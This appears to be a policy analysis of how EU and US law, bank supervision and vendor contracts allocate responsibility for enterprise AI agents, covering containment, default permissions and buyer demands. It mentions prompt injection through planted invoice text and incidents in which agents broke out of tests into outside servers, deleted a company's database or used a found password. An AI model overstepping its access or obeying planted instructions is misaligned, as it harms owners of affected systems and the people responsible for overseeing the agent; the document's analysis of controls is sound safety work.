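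The same article lets the vendor build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the customer to implement. But the Act doesn't clearly oblige the customer to implement them. For example, a vendor might specify that a person should review every rejected loan, but the bank might appoint a reviewer who sees only one rejection in fifty. *Regulating AI Agents* doubts that the duty to follow instructions covers complex oversight arrangements. A regulator could read the Act more strictly, because Article 26 requires the customer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows the instructions.

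The paper also raises the concern that the Act requires relatively little of deployers, who choose an agent's tools and permissions. This criticism is fair when the deployer assembles the agent on a configurable platform. It matters less for a finished product with few settings, because the deployer can't change much beyond them.

### How a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the bank buys a general office agent and uses it to assess loan applications, the bank becomes the provider. It must then do the risk management, logging and design work in the table's middle column, even though another company built the product.

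EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus. The original vendor must now give a customer in this position the necessary technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. Regulators will be able to fine a vendor that refuses.

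The vendor has no duty to help if it has "clearly specified" that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the documentation can be enough. If the bank goes ahead anyway, it has to make the agent safe without any right to see how it works.

Vendors have a second reason to include that sentence. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone isn't enough if the other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The exclusion is reasonable for a vendor that never designed its product to judge people, but a bank that wants to assess loans should treat it as a reason to buy a different product.

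An agent's powers depend on its tools, but *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the suppliers of those tools are mostly outside the Act's categories. The Act instead requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on what information, access and help the provider needs to comply. The European Union has now made a breach of this duty punishable by fines too, but suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt.

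That would not have saved PocketOS's database. A coding agent is not normally high-risk. Railway, the hosting company, would still have had no duty under these rules because it supplied no part of the agent.

### Later dates and a large fine

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. The European Union attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. In mid-2026, the standards were expected by the end of the year.

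A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor could therefore launch a loan agent in November 2027 and avoid the duties for a while. The exemption probably helps agent vendors less than it helps makers of static software, because agent vendors change their products so often.

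Authorities can fine a company that breaks these duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A vendor with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million, while one with a turnover of €10 million risks up to €300,000. Authorities can also order a product off the market.

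But vendors mostly check their own compliance, and no regulator has to approve the typical agent before sale. Vendors also initially decide whether their product is high-risk, which can be difficult. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a study in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of them.

Article 55 of the Act already affects the invoice agent indirectly. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act considers a "systemic risk", to test these models, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

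A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. By mid-2026 it had 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. Signatories must always consider four risks, including loss of control and help with cyberattacks, and they test models both alone and with tools attached. Developers choose suitable safeguards and justify their choice, but the Code does not prescribe emergency stops or other specific ways to control an agent. So somebody has probably tested the model in the bank's agent for dangerous abilities, but nobody has to have built a checkpoint between the model and the payment system.

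### The Cyber Resilience Act and hosted agents

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, may do more to improve default settings. It applies to hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks, whatever the customer uses it for, so an invoice agent doesn't have to be high-risk to be covered.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell these products in a secure default configuration, protect them against unauthorised access, limit the parts an attacker can reach, record relevant activity and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A business customer can agree to weaker defaults only for a tailor-made product. The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning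 that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product or that a severe incident has affected its security.

This turns the central idea of America's secure-by-design campaign into law. Whether the law covers an agent depends on how the vendor delivers it. The law covers software that the bank installs. It also covers the vendor's servers if an installed product needs them to work, as with a desktop assistant that sends each task to the vendor's computers. It generally doesn't cover an agent that customers reach only through a web browser. That agent may instead fall under the EU's NIS2 Directive, which makes larger cloud companies manage the risks to their own systems but doesn't require secure defaults in what they sell. Two agents with the same powers could therefore face different rules because one comes with a small desktop program. That is hard to justify, since only the vendor can limit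 a hosted agent's network traffic.

The law also focuses on attacks, so it suits the false invoice, where a fraudster plants an instruction. It fits less well when an agent finds an old password and uses it to enter a stranger's server, because nobody has attacked the agent. The requirement to limit a product's harm to the availability of other networks' services might help in that case.

The rule that products must not ship with known exploitable vulnerabilities is also hard to apply to prompt injection, because every current language model can be fooled by hidden text. Read literally, the rule could keep most agents off the market. Under a more sensible reading, regulators would treat the model's weakness as a known condition and check whether the rest of the product limits the damage. The requirements depend on a risk assessment, which leaves room for this reading. If regulators adopt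 it, vendors would have a strong legal reason to build tool gateways and narrow permissions.

Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, so its vendor doesn't have to prove its cybersecurity twice.

### Three American state laws

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, applies from January 2027 to automated decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that, like the EU's Act, it gives developers and deployers different obligations. Developers have to give deployers information about the system, and deployers have to tell people when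 they use it and explain unfavourable decisions. The state's attorney general enforces the law. It could help someone whom an agent has wrongly refused a loan, but it doesn't require anyone to limit what the agent can access.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027 to companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would also have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban, which was the closest the bill came to requiring controls.

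Illinois's SB 315 takes much the same approach to large model developers and adds independent audits. Each developer still writes its own framework, and the audits can show whether the developer follows it.

The New York and Illinois measures mainly address catastrophes, such as large-scale deaths or damage of around $1 billion. A developer's framework may well cover how it isolates its own tests, which would have been relevant to OpenAI in July. Neither measure specifies what permissions an agent platform should ship with or how a bank should configure them. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that laws like New York's have an advantage because a developer's size is easier to establish than a product's intended purpose. The disadvantage is that a small company can build a dangerous agent without having any duties under these laws.

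### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a review of advanced models before release, but companies can choose whether to take part, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers:

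- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts.

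The second layer could have helped in July. OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and a team assigned to check would have had a fair chance of noticing. Under the accord, the board also has fewer excuses for not knowing about a failure.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. PYMNTS points out that it carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. A bank therefore can't use the audits to compare vendors unless the vendors choose to share them. The FTC might accuse a company of deceiving the public if it signed the accord and then did nothing, but the case would be difficult because the commitments are so general. The accord leaves open whether to write the commitments into law later.

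It also covers only companies that train and deploy advanced models. Enterprise vendors such as ServiceNow and HubSpot have not signed it. Even full compliance would not have changed the default setting that let ServiceNow's weaker agents enlist more powerful ones.

### Singapore's framework and the American standards

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It is more practical for these organisations than the accord.

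The framework has four parts. An organisation should first decide whether an agent suits the task, and limit its tools, data and autonomy before deployment. It should then name the people responsible and set the points at which a person must approve an action. The third part covers technical controls, tests before release, gradual introduction and monitoring afterwards. The fourth covers informing and training the people who use the agent. Model developers, platforms and tool suppliers also have responsibilities under the framework, and the organisation should agree with them who does what. Ignoring the framework carries no penalty, although a court might consider it when deciding what a careful company would have done.

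In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards, support open protocols for communication between agents, and fund and conduct research on agent security and identity. So far, NIST has mostly gathered opinions. It has collected responses from Anthropic and others to the request for information, consulted on how software agents should prove their identity and receive permissions, and organised discussions with companies about obstacles to adoption. It is also adapting its large catalogue of security controls to AI, with versions for single agents and for groups of agents.

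NIST cannot fine anyone, and these documents don't require anyone to build anything. They could still become important, because lawmakers, courts and buyers often adopt NIST's terms when they need a definition of good practice. The identity work would probably help the bank most. If products share a standard way to give each agent its own login and a short list of permissions, the bank won't have to let the agent use an employee's login.

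### Bank supervisors

The rules that apply most clearly to the invoice agent cover outsourcing in general, not AI specifically. Bank supervisors have long held that a bank remains responsible for work it hires someone else to do.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It makes a financial company "fully responsible" for meeting its legal obligations when it uses an outside technology supplier. The company must assess the supplier beforehand, keep a register of such contracts and report major incidents. If the service supports an important function, the contract must give the company rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the company needs a plan for ending the arrangement. Under British rules, a bank also cannot outsource its responsibility, and supervisors can hold a senior manager personally accountable for failures in the manager's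 area.

American supervisors took the same position in their 2023 joint guidance on outside suppliers. Their decision to fine Capital One but not Amazon illustrates this position. In April 2026 they revised their separate guidance on the risks of banks' models, but excluded generative and agentic AI because the technology was changing so quickly. American banks therefore know that they are responsible for their agents, but have less official advice on how to test them.

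The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, PYMNTS reports. That demand doesn't concern the banks' own agents, but some controls guard against both attacks and agents' mistakes. A payment system that rejects unverified accounts, for example, does so whether an intruder made the request or an agent made it by mistake.

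A strength of this approach is that it doesn't depend on classifying the agent. If £8,400 goes to a fraudster, the supervisor can ask why the payment system didn't compare two account numbers, whether or not the vendor had promised that the model would resist prompt injection. The duty also covers the bank's own choices about suppliers, limits and staff, which a vendor cannot make for it.

Being responsible for an agent doesn't give a bank access to the vendor's servers. If the vendor refuses to limit the agent's network traffic, the bank can accept the risk, give the agent fewer tasks or choose another vendor. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) deals with part of this problem by letting EU authorities directly supervise the most important technology suppliers. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A young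 company that sells invoice agents is unlikely to be added soon.

Most enterprises have no such supervisor. No authority would have checked where PocketOS stored its access tokens before the company let a coding agent work on its files.

### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, 463 experts from 34 countries published an open letter calling for stronger containment. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook. dpa-AFX quotes three recommendations:

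- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt "high-assurance containment systems" immediately, and at first air-gap these models by default.
- Governments and experts should help to create an international body that sets standards for safer ways to give models more access, and that tracks failures.
- Organisations must report security incidents involving a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make them public.

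An air gap separates a computer from outside networks, including the internet. It would have been effective in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, which led to break-ins only because agents could reach the internet. The case for an air gap is especially strong in Anthropic's tests, where a live connection had gone unnoticed. An air gap is also easier to check than a long list of permitted addresses.

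Air-gapping is a poor default for agents at work, because an air-gapped invoice agent couldn't receive a supplier's email or ask an outside bank to make a payment. The letter covers organisations that deploy cyber-capable models as well as those that test them, and the leading general-purpose models are now capable of cyberattacks. Taken literally, the default could stop companies from using those models in most office agents until the new body had approved other methods. The proposal is much more convincing for tests of hacking ability and for unreleased models than for a payment agent whose tools and destinations are already limited.

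Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, takes a different view of the need for new institutions. According to CNA, she told Reuters on the Friday before the letter appeared that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Article 55 partly supports her view. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, and this year's break-ins happened in tests and training. Because Article 55 also mentions risks that stem from developing a systemic-risk model, a company and a regulator could disagree about which provision governs a test like OpenAI's. The Act has no general rule that such tests must take place behind a verified boundary.

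Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA reports that he has attributed the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures, not to existential risks from AI. He may be right about the cause, since the scientists describe some of the failures as lapses in ordinary security practice. But if the cause is bad engineering, that is a reason to set engineering standards, just as electrical faults led to wiring rules. LeCun's point is a stronger argument against treating the incidents as evidence that AI is about to escape human control.

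Of the three proposals, the incident register may be the most valuable to enterprises. No one currently knows how often containment fails, and a register would let a bank check whether a vendor's last three failures involved the same weakness. It would need to include failures of deployed agents as well as laboratory failures.

### Immature standards and fixed costs

Critics of mandatory controls argue that nobody yet knows which controls to require. The EU, for example, had to postpone its main duties partly because the standards weren't ready. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* (2026), a working draft, likewise warns that it is hard to tell effective policies from useless or harmful ones in a field that changes this fast.

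Test results for agent security give lawmakers a reason not to prescribe a particular design. CaMeL stopped every attack in the AgentDyn tests but completed no tasks. If a regulator had required such a design in 2025, it would have required agents that could not do flexible office work. Companies may also keep following a detailed rule to avoid a fine, even after better methods appear.

The argument is weaker against a duty to include basic mechanisms. A legislature doesn't need a benchmark to require that each agent can have its own login, customers can withhold a permission, logs are out of the agent's reach, and an administrator can stop one agent without stopping all of them. Any authority could check these features on a running product. Some agents in the AI Agent Index had no documented way to stop them, so even this modest duty would probably change some products. A requirement for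 an "appropriate level" of robustness is much harder to apply without a standard, so it is reasonable for that duty to start later.

The other common objection is that compliance has fixed costs, which favour large companies. Suppose the tests, documents and legal advice cost a vendor $400,000 a year. That is $400 per customer for a vendor with 1,000 customers, but $20,000 per customer for a vendor with 20, which may have to close or sell itself to the larger rival. Customers would then have fewer products to choose from and less power to negotiate better terms.

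The EU's amendments let small and mid-sized companies use simpler technical documents and a quality system suited to their size, and lower the maximum fines they face. New York instead exempts companies below a certain revenue. The EU's method is better suited to agents, because a small vendor's agent can empty a bank account just as a large vendor's can. Lighter paperwork doesn't reduce the cost of building the controls, but small vendors could avoid much of that cost by using a platform that already includes them.

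Fixed costs are another argument against placing the duty on enterprises. Each enterprise would have to build and document its own gateway, while a vendor can spread the cost across its customers. Small firms would be the least able to pay. They would bear less of the cost if the law required vendors to build the mechanisms and enterprises to configure them carefully than if it imposed bank-style responsibility on everyone.

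Placing a duty on one party also affects how much the other does. In a model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak minimum for the specialist alone can lead the creator to do less. The opt-out in Article 25 could have a similar effect, because a vendor that excludes high-risk uses leaves the customer with the duties but keeps the knowledge needed to meet them. Lawmakers could narrow the opt-out by requiring every agent vendor to disclose known failure modes to its business customers, regardless of what its documentation excludes. This would take a vendor little work, since it would only share what it already knows.

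## What enterprise buyers can obtain by contract and collective demand

A bank can ask in its contract for a vendor to disclose an agent's known failure modes, even if no law requires it. It can also ask for limits on the agent's network access, a separate login for each agent, or a larger payment if something goes wrong. How much the vendor concedes depends on how much it wants the bank's business. Most customers are too small to negotiate and accept whatever terms the vendor publishes.

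### The published terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review the model's output. Anthropic supplies the service "as is", without promising that it is accurate or error-free. The terms cap each side's liability to the other at the previous 12 months' fees and exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses.

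Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the customer decides what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, and is responsible for the agent's actions, for overseeing it and for any payments it makes. OpenAI added these duties on 30 September, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

Reworked, a trade publication, finds much the same pattern at Microsoft and Google. Splunk, which sells software for searching and monitoring log data, offers customers a little better terms for its agent features. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* reads Splunk's terms as making it liable for defects in those features. But customers must review and approve what the agents do, and if a customer misconfigures the product, it must cover the resulting claims against Splunk.

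| Supplier | Who answers for the agent's actions | Warranty and limit on liability | Indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customer, including payments and oversight | "As is"; typically 12 months' fees | OpenAI covers intellectual property claims |
| Anthropic | Customer, for all activity under its account | "As is"; 12 months' fees | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims; customer covers claims from breaking the usage policy |
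| Microsoft | Customer, for how it uses Copilot's output | No guarantee of accuracy; typically 12 months' fees | Microsoft covers copyright claims |
| Google | Customer, for how it uses the output | No guarantee of accuracy; typically 12 months' fees | Google covers intellectual property claims |
| Splunk | Customer reviews and approves actions | Splunk answers for defects, gross negligence and broken promises | Customer covers claims from misuse, misconfiguration or missing oversight |

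The customer's first problem is often proving that the vendor is liable. Suppose the bank has paid Anthropic £60,000 in the past year, and its agent sends £8,400 to a fraudster. The loss is far below the £60,000 cap, but the bank must first show that Anthropic was careless or broke a promise, and Anthropic never promised that the model would ignore hidden text. If the fraud reached £2 million before anyone noticed, the bank could recover at most £60,000, even after proving negligence. The indemnity wouldn't help with the hosting company's £30,000 claim, because that claim is about deleted files, not intellectual property.

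For trial versions, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* remove the indemnity and lower the cap to $1,000 if the fees were higher. Vendors often release new agent features as previews, so customers may have the least protection when a feature is newest.

The customer's own indemnity can cost far more. The customer must pay, without a cap, for claims against Anthropic that arise from use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. Since 12 November, that policy has required human oversight of high-impact decisions about people, as Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) explains. If the bank lets an agent reject loan applications without a human reviewer and an applicant sues Anthropic, the bank could owe the whole judgment, except for any part that results from Anthropic's own wrongdoing.

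OpenAI indemnifies customers against intellectual property claims, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. An agent vendor could similarly promise to cover losses from prompt injection for any customer that left the default protections on. That would give the customer a reason to keep the protections on and the vendor a reason to make them work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to offer this in its published terms.

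Splunk's misconfiguration clause raises the opposite problem. A buyer should settle in writing whether leaving the default permissions alone counts as misconfiguration.

It is unclear which provider's terms contain the "solely responsible" clause that Dickinson Wright quotes. The law firm attributes it to the updated "Commercial Terms" of one of the biggest AI developers. Anthropic's agreement has nearly that title, but the phrase isn't in its late-November text, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the agreement by 21 October. OpenAI makes customers "solely responsible" for actions they take through apps connected to ChatGPT, but in a document with a different title.

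Another common claim is that only 17% of AI contracts warrant that the product will behave as its documentation describes, compared with 42% of contracts for ordinary hosted software. The figures appear to come from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. People usually cite them without saying how many contracts TermScout reviewed or how it chose them, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A warranty of this kind would be especially useful for architectural controls. A vendor cannot honestly promise that its model will never obey a hidden instruction, but it can promise that the agent contacts only listed addresses, and anyone can test that. The bank should therefore ask the vendor to document each control and guarantee that it works as documented.

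A contract cannot override some legal rights. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes one in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted. A customer who makes a mistake when dealing with an automated system can reverse certain transactions if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The right belongs to individuals, so an enterprise buyer couldn't use it against its vendor. But it gives a company whose agent sells to consumers a legal reason to add a confirmation step.

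### Banks and their customers' agents

Banks face these terms as buyers, and some have written similar ones for their own customers. Meta's Muse and other personal assistants can now log in to a bank account with the customer's password and move money. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that the bank would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. From January 2027, JPMorgan's agreement will also treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own.

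Citi and the broker Charles Schwab block such agents too. Wells Fargo has allowed them since 24 November, but "at your own risk". It treats every transaction by an agent as authorised by the customer and accepts no duty to monitor what agents do. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that in November Citi made customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, and that PNC and Citizens made similar changes. Citi doesn't place this extra liability on customers who use its own AI tools.

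The banks have a sound security reason. An agent that uses a customer's password has all of the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record. A bank's own agent creates the same problem when it uses an employee's login. JPMorgan and Citi still let customers give outside services read-only access to their account data.

Banks also have a commercial reason to restrict agents. An agent could automatically move a customer's idle money to an account with a better interest rate, and one estimate in the National Law Review article puts the cost to banks at $47 billion a year. Zhang and Xu's model suggests that a restriction that protects customers can look the same as one that protects the business.

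A clause like Wells Fargo's determines who loses the money but, unlike blocking the agent, doesn't prevent the payment. It may make some customers more careful, but a household can't inspect Muse or negotiate with Meta. The clause also may not hold in every case. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* notes that existing consumer protections may still apply. US law limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. The dispute will be over whether a customer who gave an agent the password also authorised what a hacker later did with it.

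### What buyers now ask for

Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises on these contracts, suggests attaching an "authorized action profile" for each agent to the contract. The profile lists the agent's purpose, the systems it can reach, what it may do alone, what needs approval and what it must never do. The firm also suggests technical controls that the vendor has to supply, such as read-only defaults, transaction caps and a way to reverse changes.

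The bank could turn these suggestions into six clauses. The time limits here are only illustrations.

| Clause | What the bank asks for | How the vendor would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of autonomy | The product enforces a list of permitted systems, actions and amounts | In a test, the agent completes an action that is not on the list |
| Approval points | Payments to new accounts wait for a person | A payment goes out before anyone approves it |
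| Notice of model changes | 30 days' notice, with the old version available until then | The model changes without notice |
| Audit rights | A yearly independent test of the version in use, and an inspection after a serious failure | The report is missing or covers an older version |
| Evidence after an incident | Within 24 hours, a record of what the agent read, requested and did | The record is late, incomplete or altered |
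| Right to suspend | The bank can stop the agent, and the fees, until the vendor fixes a fault | The vendor keeps charging or can't stop one agent alone |

Mayer Brown advises companies to confirm that an agent's action outside the agreed limits counts as a breach of contract. Otherwise the vendor can argue that the service performed as described even though the agent exceeded those limits. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should buy ten chairs at $100 each but gets stuck in a loop and places a thousand orders for one chair each. The bill is $100,000, and the customer might argue that the vendor was grossly negligent in order to get past the liability cap. A transaction cap of ten orders would have limited the bill to $1,000 and avoided that dispute.

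Existing rights to notice may not cover the changes that matter most. Under its services agreement, OpenAI tells customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they have five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that makes a model more likely to act without asking adds to what the model can do, so it might not trigger the notice. The bank needs time to repeat its invoice tests on the new version before using it for real payments.

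A vendor with a thousand customers can't host a separate audit for each one, and each auditor might see other customers' data. One independent report shared with all customers is a reasonable substitute for routine audits, but only if it covers the product's real settings. Some buyers need more because their regulators require it. New York's financial regulator told companies in October 2025 to address AI use and audit rights in their vendor contracts, according to Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026).

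That article also advises buyers to check how a contract defines "incident". A contract written for ordinary software may require the vendor to give notice only when an intruder gets in. Under such a contract, if an agent misreads an instruction and deletes files, the vendor may have no duty to report it or preserve the records.

Confidentiality clauses can limit whom a customer may share the evidence with. Anthropic's terms let a customer share Anthropic's confidential information only with its staff, agents and advisers, unless the law requires disclosure. The bank owns what it sent to the model and what came back, so it can give those records to the hosting company whose files its agent deleted. It might need permission, or a court order, to hand over Anthropic's internal analysis of why the model deleted them. The bank could ask for that permission in advance.

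Payment terms can discourage a buyer from using a right to suspend an agent. Anthropic's customers can already end the agreement at any time. But OpenAI's business terms make fees generally non-refundable, and ConductAtlas reports that customers can't normally cancel a minimum spending commitment. A bank that has paid for a year may hesitate to stop an agent over a suspected fault, especially if it has cut the staff who did the work before.

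A vendor may agree to a higher liability cap for a higher fee, or accept unlimited liability for one narrow kind of failure. If the bank has to choose between a control on the agent and the right to more compensation, it should usually choose the control. Raising the cap from £60,000 to £600,000 helps only after a large loss, and only if the bank wins its claim and the vendor can pay.

### How a requirement could reach other customers

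A contract clause protects the bank that negotiated it, but if the vendor builds a feature to satisfy that clause, the feature can protect everyone who uses the product. In a hypothetical example, ten large banks use the same agent platform, and each brings the vendor $1 million in profit a year. They want a network limit that would cost the vendor $4 million a year.

If a vendor has ten bank customers worth $1 million each, and a limit on its agents would cost $4 million to build, it would rather lose one bank than build the limit. But if all ten banks require the limit in their next contracts, the vendor stands to lose $10 million and will build it. Five banks would be enough, provided each is willing to leave and has an alternative.

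The requirement also needs a test that the product can fail. If the requirement were only "appropriate network security", the vendor could claim success without changing anything. A better test is to have the agent request an address not on the list and check whether the request gets out. The contract then has to attach consequences to the result, for example by letting each bank withhold payment until the product passes.

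The vendor then has to decide whether to include the limit for every customer or only for the banks. Suppose a separate edition for the banks would cost an extra $2 million a year to maintain, while including the limit for everybody would cost $500,000 in extra support. One edition is cheaper, so smaller customers get the limit without asking for it. But if the limit broke some of their workflows and the vendor lost $3 million in profit because customers left, two editions would be cheaper.

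The vendor's third option is to sell one edition that includes the limit but leaves it off unless a customer turns it on. This satisfies the banks without inconveniencing other customers. It is probably the most common outcome, and it resembles what Snowflake did with multi-factor authentication before the thefts. Demand from large buyers is therefore more effective at making controls widely available than at getting them turned on by default.

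The banks could also demand that the limit be turned on for all new customers, because their own suppliers may use the same product and a supplier's compromised agent can send the banks false invoices. This matters less to them than protecting their own accounts, so they would probably concede the point early in the negotiation.

### What earlier purchasing demands achieved

In April 2025, Patrick Opet, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer, published an open letter to the bank's technology suppliers. He complained that competition led software makers to prioritize new features over security, and called for secure defaults and continuous evidence that controls work. One of his examples was an AI calendar assistant connected to a company's email. JPMorgan planned to spend about $18 billion on technology that year, which gave suppliers a strong reason to read the letter.

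The letter contained no test, deadline or threat to stop buying, so suppliers had little reason to hurry. That August, thieves used access tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chat tool, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations. Opet had warned about this kind of connection, but four months was too short for suppliers to redesign their products, so the theft doesn't prove that the letter failed. In September the Cloud Security Alliance addressed some of Opet's concerns by publishing a framework of security features that hosted business software should offer customers. It is hard to point to a default setting that any supplier changed because of the letter.

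The payment-card industry went much further. In December 2004, Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies introduced a joint security standard that every business accepting their cards has to follow. The largest merchants normally need a formal assessment each year, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire. Card companies can fine a merchant's bank for violations, and the bank usually passes the fine on to the merchant.

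The closest parallel to agents is a separate standard for the software inside shops' payment systems. It banned products from storing the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe after a payment. From July 2010, Visa required merchants' banks in the United States to make sure merchants used only software that met the standard. Software makers had to change their products or lose the market, so even small shops got safer software without negotiating for it.

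The main standard has a poorer record on compliance. Verizon's surveys of assessed organisations found that only 28% fully complied in 2019, down from 55% three years earlier. Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and criminals stole about 40 million card numbers from it before the end of the year. Annual assessments would suit agents even less, because a vendor may change the model several times between them.

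Changing who paid for card fraud produced a clearer result. Since October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card used in an American shop has generally fallen on whichever side, the merchant or the card's issuer, had not adopted chip technology. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell by about three-quarters within roughly three years at merchants that had adopted chip technology. Some of the fraud moved online, where the chip gave no protection. The rule worked well because anyone could see whether a shop had a chip reader.

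Agent buyers have less power than the card companies had. Few shops could give up Visa and Mastercard, so the card companies could set conditions for the whole market, whereas ten banks can withhold only their own business. A cloud marketplace or the maker of a widely used accounting package could exert pressure closer to Visa's by blocking agents that lack basic controls.

Governments are ordinary buyers, though very large ones. Since 2011 the United States has run FedRAMP, which assesses cloud services before federal agencies use them. It made suppliers document and test their controls against a common list. But Amazon and Microsoft also built separate government editions, so some of the stricter arrangements never reached their other customers. Both companies resemble the vendor in the invented example that finds two editions worth the cost.

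One federal customer did help to change a product for others. In 2023, hackers linked to China read State Department email stored by Microsoft. The department noticed because it paid extra for detailed logs, which customers on cheaper plans didn't have. Under pressure from CISA, Microsoft agreed that July to give customers, including companies, more logs at no extra charge. Microsoft already sold these logs, so it gave up some revenue but had little to build. Public embarrassment probably mattered as much as the government's purchasing power.

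American rules for buying AI are too recent to judge by results. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from training on their data without consent and that reduce their dependence on one vendor. It also wanted vendors to tell agencies about new AI features before adding them. Purchasing rules can also be dropped quickly, as the requirement for software suppliers to sign attestations was in January 2026.

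### The Observer proposal and PACT AI

The October article in the Observer proposes that the largest companies deploying AI agree on minimum requirements for vendors and write them into their next contracts. Vendors would have to provide independent test results relevant to the planned use, evidence after an incident, and corrective action when an agreed control fails. Buyers could suspend an agent while the vendor fixes the problem. They would also be responsible for checking the permissions and connections they gave the agent.

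The proposal has most of what Opet's letter lacked. It makes continued use depend on meeting the requirements, and it calls for tests of the intended deployment, which a general safety report on the model can't replace. It also takes into account that the vendor can't do everything.

The article's weakest point is its expectation that smaller companies will benefit as vendors build to large buyers' terms. They could plausibly benefit when a vendor adds a missing mechanism, such as a way to stop a single agent, but they wouldn't get evidence or corrective action, because no contract entitles them to either. Demanding that protective settings be on by default for everyone would help small firms most, but the article doesn't propose it.

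The article also recommends a shared record of failures modelled on ORX, an association through which financial firms have pooled anonymised reports of operational losses since 2002. ORX's banking database holds more than a million events. A similar record for agents would begin to show how often they fail at work. But banks had regulatory reasons to collect such data, since international capital rules once let them use past losses to calculate how much capital to hold. Companies that use agents have no such reason. A members-only database would also leave out the small firms and outsiders who most need to know which products fail.

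PACT AI, which began in the summer of 2026, is an early attempt to organise buyers. It brings together technical experts, insurers, civil society groups and companies that deploy AI to promote independent verification. Its members include the National Retail Federation, Mount Sinai Health System and Denver Health, according to an October article in the Observer, which suggested that the group had not yet adopted common requirements.

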